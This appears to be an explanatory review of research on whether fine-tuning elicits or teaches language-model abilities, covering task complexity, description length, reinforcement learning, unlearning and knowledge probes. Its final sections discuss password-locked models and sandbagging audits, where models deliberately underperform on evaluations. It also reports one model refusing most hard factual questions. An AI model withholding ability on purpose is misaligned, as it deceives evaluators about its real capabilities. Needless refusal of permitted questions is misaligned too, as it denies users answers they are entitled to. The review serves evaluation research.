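| Base with the URIAL prompt | 4.9 | 17.7 | 41 | 50 |
| Base fine-tuned on LIMA | 5.8 | 11.4 | 42 | 51 |
| Base with a new output layer | 14.0 | 22.6 | 66 | 55 |
| Meta's chat version | 23.0 | 32.4 | 68 | 71 |

On GSM8K, the new output layer produced 53% of the chat version's gain in the smaller model and 62% in the larger one. It also eliminated harmful responses on a safety test, as Meta's full training had.

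One GSM8K problem is to find the total cost of 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it multiplied each price by the right quantity and got $204, $160 and $330, but gave the total as $894. The chat version gave the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues take the remaining error as a sign that chat training adds deeper knowledge, which the output layer can't hold.

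Their results show that chat training changed something in the earlier layers, but the change could have made an existing ability easier to use, as happens with facts that a model has stored but can't recall. It is also rather generous to count changes to the output layer as superficial. In LLaMA-2-7B that layer has about 131 million weights, so adjusting them to match the chat model could teach the base model something new.

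### The length of the shortest program

Counting examples and choosing layers are both indirect ways of asking how much a model still lacks. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure it in bits. They define the complexity of a task T at a target score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

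C(T, δ) = the smallest length(P) for which score(P) ≥ δ

The conditional complexity, C(T, δ | θ), is defined the same way, except that the program can use a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length. The difference between the two complexities is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

A program that solves most school word problems without a language model would need rules for English, arithmetic and everyday situations, so it would presumably be very long. If a short program can solve them with the model, the model must supply the rest. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that pretrained models let short programs do many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

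No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and kept the shortest for each score. They used three kinds:

- A prompt program contains a few examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and puts them in front of every question.
- A data program contains training examples. It fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
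- A parameter program contains weights that someone has already trained, such as a LoRA correction, and adds them to the model.

The first two kinds use the model to compress their examples, so text that the model predicts well takes up very few bits. The Python script counts towards the length, but standard software libraries and the work of finding the program don't. For instance, a parameter program may result from training on 395,000 examples, but only the trained weights and the script count.

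Prompt programs generally gave the best scores at the shortest lengths, data programs at medium lengths and parameter programs at the longest. On GSM8K, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. If this was a prompt program, the script took up 3,704 of those bits and the compressed examples the other 654.

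A 151-kilobyte program, the size of a small image, raised the same model's score to 78.4%, and much larger programs hardly improved on that. This result is the basis of the reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, who found that scores kept rising. The definition includes the target score, so a task can need very little information to reach a good score and much more to reach the best one. The continued rise is therefore compatible with the hypothesis.

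Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried Chen and colleagues' method, which trains the output layer, on Olmo3-7B. It produced programs that were longer and less accurate than the alternatives. They see no reason why superficial knowledge should be limited to what one layer can express. Because the method missed much shorter and better programs, its failure to find a short, accurate program is weak evidence that none exists.

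The new definition also has a gap, because a few kilobytes can hold a lot of new facts. Choosing one of 1,024 cities takes 10 bits, so a program of about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, could teach a model the birthplaces of 1,000 invented people. The 4,358 bits are impressive because nobody could write a program that short to solve word problems without a model. So a task's conditional complexity means little until we compare it with the task's complexity without the model, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't estimate. They also don't set a length below which adaptation counts as superficial.

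### What post-training changes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the same method to compare checkpoints from different stages of training. With randomly initialised weights, the best score they could get from Olmo3-7B on GSM8K was 1.1%. After pretraining, it was 67.6%, with a program of about 5 million bits, or 0.6 megabytes. The pretrained 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 needed a program of 50 billion bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its best score of 58.4%. With the post-trained versions of both models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or roughly a kilobyte, made little further difference. Pretraining had therefore made high scores possible, and post-training had greatly shortened the program needed to reach them.

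The gigabyte figure is an upper bound, like all of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' lengths, and it is probably far too high. It is about the size of all of SmolLM3's weights, so the program seems to contain a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. They estimate that the training data takes up only about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should reach the same score with less than a thousandth of the length.

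Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. No known program of any length got the pretrained checkpoint to 82.8%. That looks more like teaching than elicitation, although a better program might exist. SmolLM3 also went through 3.2 trillion tokens of midtraining between these two checkpoints, which may account for some of the gain.

The post-training data for both models included examples based on GSM8K's training questions and on IFEval, the instruction-following test in the same comparison. A post-trained model would need only a short program for tasks it had just been trained on, whether that training had elicited the skill or taught it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues added two other tasks to address this problem, but the figures above come from GSM8K.

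### Counting the bits that carry over

A different measure tracks the information a model takes in during fine-tuning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, partly for safety testing. Someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous capability that a model's normal answers don't reveal, but teaching a model a capability it lacks should take much more of both.

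The measure uses the model's loss on each answer, which in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of one half is a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one sixteenth is a loss of 4 bits. Excess description length, or EDL, is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i just before the model first trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average loss on new test examples.

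Suppose a model trains on five examples, and its final test loss is 0.4 bits.

| Example | Probability of the correct answer before training on it | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 66% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 76% | 0.4 |
| Total | | 8.0 |

The EDL is 8.0 − 5 × 0.4 = 6.0 bits. Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people who have identical copies of the model and the same list of questions. One of them also has the answers, and sends them to the other in a code based on the model's predictions. Both train their copies on each answer before the next one is sent. Sending the five answers takes 8 bits, but with the final model, sending the answers to five new questions would take only 2. The difference of 6 bits is the information the model has absorbed from training that carries over to new questions.

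EDL counts only learning that carries over to new examples. If the training answers are random, a model may memorise all of them, but its test loss doesn't improve and the EDL is about zero. This makes EDL less useful for the factual questions in the rest of the debate. The birthplaces of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people were also random, so teaching a model some of them would add almost nothing to its EDL on questions about other people. EDL could measure the model's learning to answer birthplace questions, but not its learning of the birthplaces in the training set.

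### How the two patterns should differ

Elicitation and teaching should produce different patterns of improvement as training data grows. A model that already has a skill needs only a few examples to show which skill to use. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4" or "a simple addition problem". One solved example can show which answer is wanted, and later examples add very little. A model that lacks the skill may need to see many parts of it before it can solve any new problems.

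The next table continues the five-example calculation, with a loss of 0.4 bits on each further example. The losses for teaching are invented. They are 4 bits on each of the first five examples, with no improvement on the test, and fall from 3.5 to 1.5 bits in steps of 0.5 over the next five. After that, the training and test losses both stay at 1 bit.

| Examples | Elicitation: EDL (bits) | Elicitation: EDL per example | Teaching: EDL (bits) | Teaching: EDL per example |
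|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.60 | 22.5 | 2.25 |
| 40 | 6.0 | 0.15 | 22.5 | 0.56 |

EDL per example falls from the start in elicitation, but in teaching it rises while the model is learning the skill and then falls. Teaching also has a larger total EDL relative to the improvement.

Learning the answer format can look like elicitation. If every training answer begins with "The answer is", a model learns the phrase within a few examples and uses it on all new questions. EDL per example then starts high and soon falls, as it does in elicitation, even if the model can't yet do the task. It may rise later as the model learns the skill, but an experiment with too few examples would miss the rise. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting the loss only on the words that give the answer. In Raghavendra and colleagues' error analysis, models needed about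 100 examples to learn the format, which suggests how long the confusion might last.

The companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), tested these predictions on several model families, with tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Often, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance.

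These patterns would be of little use if researchers had to rely on them to decide which tasks were elicitation. The best evidence comes from an intervention by Donoway and colleagues, who first taught models multiplication written with operators, so they knew the models had the skill. They then measured EDL on a task that had previously shown the teaching pattern. It now showed the elicitation pattern, and the information required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

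The number of parameters that have to change may also help distinguish elicitation from teaching. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could produce up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, less than the short program for Olmo3-32B, and that seems too little to contain a new skill. However, producing 95% of the improvement took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

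EDL depends on the training method as well as the model. A poorly chosen learning rate changes the losses, and therefore EDL, even if the model starts with the same abilities, so comparisons need to use the same training method throughout. There is also no fixed number of bits at which elicitation becomes teaching, and a model that has half of a skill will presumably fall somewhere in between.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

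Donoway and colleagues have worked out EDL only for supervised fine-tuning, where each example comes with an answer. For reinforcement learning, most of the argument has been about pass@k. If a base model can solve a problem in one of 256 attempts, a trained model that solves it on the first attempt may just have become more likely to produce a solution the base model could already produce.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program checks each final answer. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when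 each had 128 attempts per problem. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and in questions about images.

With that many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are also unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

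They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely and can even make some of them disappear. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve. They tested open models available in early 2025 and suggest that longer training and better exploration might produce different results. Yang and colleagues' later experiment on factual questions gave a similar result.

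Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training might get stuck. In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, a model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution gets a reward of 1 or 0. The training signal for a solution is its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

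If every solution to a problem fails, the rewards and their average are all 0, so the advantages are 0 too. The model then learns nothing from these problems, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

Cai and colleagues sampled 256 solutions per problem from a model to find the problems it rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then trained it with GRPO on a larger set. After three such rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

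The gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone, because the worked solutions may have supplied the missing methods. It also reveals a conflict between the tests. By pass@256, the models gained new abilities. But worked solutions to 60 problems would add little to the length of a program, so by task complexity the same change could look like elicitation. (The program would also have to include the problems and answers for the GRPO stage, which would make it longer.)

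*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create abilities without such help. On this view, training improves small steps the model can already do, and these combine into longer solutions that the base model never produces. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raised its success rate on each step to 90%, it would solve the problem about 12% of the time.

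The base model could already produce every step in that solution, but not the complete solution, at least in any practical number of attempts. Whether to call the result a new ability depends partly on how many attempts are allowed. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually include a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. Anyone claiming that reinforcement learning has or hasn't added an ability therefore needs to state how many attempts the base model had.

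## Measuring what a model knows and can do

A model can fail a question about a fact it has stored, then answer correctly when given a different prompt, time to reason or a little fine-tuning. Its score on factual questions is therefore a lower bound on how much it has stored.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction for skills. A model exhibits a capability if it does well on typical examples of a task. It possesses the capability if it would do well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability. Telling a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because someone may later find a better prompt.

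Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can produce a text without having memorised it, for example by adding two numbers it has never seen together. The lower bound therefore holds only after subtracting correct answers produced this way and lucky guesses. Researchers who try twenty prompts and report the best one should choose that prompt using separate questions, because otherwise part of the score will be luck.

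The best way to check a method is to use it on a model whose knowledge is already certain.

### Facts that a model was meant to forget

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Afterwards the model fails questions about that knowledge, but the facts may still be in its weights and only be harder to recall. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a test for whether the facts are gone. They count a fact as removed only if the weights would look the same had the fact been different. For example, if a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, nobody could tell from its weights whether the right year was 1948 or 1949.

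One of their datasets paired major events of the 20th century with the years in which they happened. They divided the facts into five parts of 157 questions each and then took three steps with Llama 3 8B:

1. They applied an unlearning method to all five parts, written as plain statements.
2. They retrained the model on four of the parts (628 facts), written as multiple-choice questions.
3. They tested it on the fifth part.

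The year of one event says little about the year of another, so the retraining could hardly teach the model the answers in the fifth part. Deeb and Roger then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The original model gets the retraining too, so both models have had the same practice with the format. When unlearning reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, the recovery rate for facts from pretraining was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, so most of the "forgotten" facts were still in the weights.

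The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge is recovered, because a model with no knowledge still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scores 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 70.4% and a lead over chance that is 83% of the original model's. A model that had lost all its knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 31%.

To check that the retraining wasn't teaching the answers, Deeb and Roger used invented people with random birth years. They took a model that had never seen these birth years, retrained it on four of the data's five parts, and tested it on the fifth. Its best score was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected by chance, and some of the excess probably comes from reporting the best of several training settings. Learning some of the birth years evidently does little to help a model guess the others.

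This control applies to the dataset with the weakest recovery. When Llama had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%, which is close to what guessing would give. For the historical events, where recovery was strong, there was no comparison model that had not been trained on them, and general knowledge of the period could have helped with some answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuned facts are easier to remove because fine-tuning makes shallower changes. If so, tests that teach a model new facts and then remove them will make unlearning look more effective than it is.

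In another experiment, they made sure the facts stayed in the network. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the network's layers, reaching 98% accuracy, and froze those layers. They trained only the second half to hide some people's birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on a separate set of hidden birthdays brought it back to 83%. That is below the original 98%, but accuracy on the birthdays the model was supposed to keep giving had also fallen, to 82%.

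High recovery is good evidence that the model has the facts, but low recovery doesn't show as clearly that it lacks them. A method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, in which case learning to give one hidden fact would not help the model give the others.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose researchers want to know how many composers' birthplaces a base model has stored. All the numbers in this example are invented.

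1. They collect 1,600 composers, keep 1,000 for the test, and use 500 for fine-tuning and 100 to decide when to stop.
2. They ask the test questions with a few solved examples in the prompt. The model answers 38% correctly.
3. They fit a simple classifier to the 500 training composers, so that it can guess a birthplace from a name. It gets 8% of the test questions right.
4. They fine-tune the model on the 500 composers and ask the test questions again. The score rises to 55%.
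5. They repeat steps 2 and 4 with a control model. Its pretraining was the same except that it left out every document that mentions one of the 1,000 test composers.

| | Few-shot score (%) | Score after QA fine-tuning (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model being tested | 38 | 55 | 17 |
| Control model | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The control model can't have stored the test facts, so its 14% comes from guessing. Fine-tuning may have taught it that many composers come from Vienna or Paris, and it could guess an Italian city from an Italian name. Subtracting 14 from the tested model's 55 leaves 41 points, so the tested model had stored at least about 410 of the 1,000 birthplaces.

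The true number is probably higher, because the tested model will have stored some of the birthplaces that the control model guessed. If guesses succeed equally often on stored and unstored facts, the estimate becomes

(0.55 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) = 0.48

The fine-tuning gain needs the same correction. The control model had no stored facts to extract but still gained 5 points, so about 12 of the tested model's 17 points are evidence of extraction. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the 12-point estimate is about 5 points either way if the four scores are independent.

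Without the control model, the researchers could have subtracted only the classifier's 8%, and their lower bound would have been 47 points instead of 41, because a pretrained model can guess better than a simple classifier. The tested model's wrong answers on 45% of the questions don't show that it lacks those facts. It might answer some of those questions correctly if the prompt included the opening of the composer's Wikipedia article, as in Calderon and colleagues' storage test, though the control model should get the same text.

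Other results would support different conclusions:

| Few-shot score | After QA fine-tuning | Control model after the same fine-tuning | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The model had stored the facts and could already recall them |
| Low | High | Low | The model had stored the facts, and training made them answerable |
| Low | High | High | The training taught a way to guess or leaked the answers |
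| Low | Low | Low | The facts are absent, or this method can't reach them |
| High | Low | Low | The training damaged recall, so the few-shot score is the better lower bound |

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on all their data and some without documents related to hazardous biology. They then fine-tuned one model of each kind on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents that also excluded this material. On 868 questions about hazardous biology, accuracy rose from 43.6% to 45.6% for the model pretrained on all the data and from 33.9% to 35.8% for the one pretrained on filtered data.

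The two gains were almost identical, and both were small enough that they could be due to chance. The gap of about 10 points between the models remained, so O'Brien and colleagues concluded that the filtered model knew less and wasn't just unused to multiple-choice questions. The experiment is weaker evidence about extraction in general, because both models had already trained on a large collection of instructions and questions late in pretraining.

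A guessing baseline is hard to set for a multiple-choice test. On the original questions, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, but the filtered model still scored about 9 points above chance on the remaining questions. When the researchers hid the options and compared the probability of each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance.

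Few evaluators can afford to pretrain a control model. They could instead test the same model on similar facts that it can't have seen, such as events from after its training data ended. Its score on those facts estimates how well it could guess the original answers, but only if the new facts are as easy to guess as the old ones.

### Estimating a model's size from its knowledge

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the number of parameters in their main models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tries to estimate this number from how many obscure facts a model can give, because a model has to store a fact like the founding year of a minor museum but can work out the answer to a mathematics problem. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so storing more facts requires a larger model.

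That limit on its own says almost nothing about the size of a real model. Li's test has 1,400 questions, and a founding year takes about 9 bits if it could be any year in the last five centuries. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 1,400 such answers would fit into 3,500 parameters. The size estimates really depend on a curve that Li fitted to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

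accuracy (%) = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The slope comes from Li, and the constant follows from the published estimates. GPT-5.5's score of 82.6% corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a model that loses 10 points by failing to recall stored facts will look about 4.3 times smaller than it is. The curve partly corrects for such failures, since the open models also fail to recall facts they have stored, but it can't correct for a model that recalls unusually well or badly for its size.

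Li's results contain large differences of this kind. Thinking raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of results, but by 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the fitted curve, that gain would make the model's estimated size 12 times larger. Refusals matter even more. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make its estimated size about 22 times smaller. Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85% of the questions in one of the harder groups, while its predecessor refused 15%.

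Li therefore describes the estimates for models that often refuse to answer as lower bounds. Refusals do lower the estimates, but other errors can raise them. The curve overestimated the size of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models by a factor of about 3.5 to 4, and that of NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B by a factor of 7. Training data also affects scores, as when Lin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model beat a far larger one on SimpleQA.

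The estimates also depend on the scoring rules. The first version of the paper estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that the code subtracted points for wrong answers but reset negative scores to zero, which helped small models most. They also identified 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they offered as evidence that the method was unreliable, not as a better estimate. Li agreed that the method couldn't yet size closed models reliably, and listed 12 ways of scoring and fitting the data that gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. The revised version doesn't penalize wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions, but its prediction interval still doesn't include the uncertainty from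 the choice of scoring rule.

A more reliable finding is that models of a given size have barely improved on these questions. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The result held up when Sturb and LawrenceC checked the first version. Developers added a lot of QA data to pretraining over this period. If that data had enabled models to answer questions about many more obscure facts, newer models should have done clearly better than older ones of the same size. A smaller benefit is still possible, since the top of the interval is about 4 points a year.

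### Skills that a model was trained to withhold

Skills have no equivalent of held-out facts, so Greenblatt and colleagues created models whose abilities they could measure independently. They trained the models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password measured each model's actual ability, so the researchers could measure how much of that ability fine-tuning recovered without the password.

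For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. One likely reason is that a choice among four options carries at most 2 bits of information, while a worked solution shows the model much more about how to respond.

Fine-tuning didn't always work. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance stayed well below the model's true ability, no matter how many demonstrations were used. Fine-tuning was also not very effective when the demonstrations came from subjects in which the models had not learned to withhold their ability. Reinforcement learning could replace demonstrations, but only if the model sometimes succeeded without help. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had evaluated Claude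 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Their results suggest that this method could underestimate the newer model's ability.

The UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic studied deliberate underperformance in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test restored full performance in every model that was withholding a skill, but training on a different test did not.

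Even when it could use fine-tuning, the second team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because a demonstration sometimes improved the honest models too. A sudden gain shows that the earlier score was too low, but not why. The model may have learned to hold back, or it may have misunderstood what kind of answer the test required, as base models often do.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that models that researchers have trained to withhold a skill may also be easier to unlock than models that withhold one for other reasons. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) have since built test models that resist elicitation much better than earlier ones, so one successful demonstration does not guarantee success on future models.

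### How much training an evaluation should use

Developers test for dangerous capabilities before they release a model, and if the score is too low, they could release it with too few safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore recommends looking for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting and computing power. It cites a security benchmark on which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved performance by up to 20 times. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues went further, recommending that developers fine-tune on examples of the evaluation itself to remove any underperformance.

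One objection is that enough training can teach a model almost anything, so a high score after thousands of worked solutions may reflect the training data more than what the model already knew. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that there is "no clear boundary" for how much elicitation to do, since some further improvement is always possible.

Whether fine-tuning elicits a skill or teaches it doesn't matter much when the test is meant to measure what someone could do with the model, as long as the evaluation uses a realistic budget. The difference matters a great deal when the test is meant to measure what the model learned in pretraining, because heavy training on the skill itself can then give the wrong answer.

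Researchers have tried to tell hidden abilities from missing ones by how much retraining a model needs, on the assumption that a hidden ability should return faster than a missing one can develop. Several results support this assumption. O'Brien and colleagues found that models pretrained on data filtered to exclude a subject still substantially resisted learning it after training on 300 million tokens about it. Knowledge that other methods had suppressed after pretraining came back quickly, even with retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles about other subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models with 1.8 billion parameters needed one-thirteenth as much text to regain an unlearned subject as they needed to learn it when the relevant tokens had been missing from pretraining.

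But slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge is absent. *DETER* (2026) describes models whose pretraining included medical text but also trained them to suppress medical knowledge. At about a billion parameters, undoing the suppression took roughly 20 times as much fine-tuning as teaching medicine to a model whose pretraining data had excluded it. A measure in bits has the same weakness if it counts only what a model takes in during retraining.

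Evaluators can avoid most of this problem when they test for facts. Deeb and Roger could retrain on hundreds of questions because none of them contained the test answers, and their experiment with invented birthdays showed how little such training teaches a model about those answers. Heavy training on separate facts is therefore safe in this respect, although training for too long can still damage recall.

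For skills, a single score after heavy training is hard to interpret. Evaluators could report scores after 1, 100 and 10,000 demonstrations, and give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If one demonstration greatly improved the tested model but not the other, that would suggest the tested model already had the skill. If both models improved slowly and by similar amounts, the training probably taught them most of what they could do.
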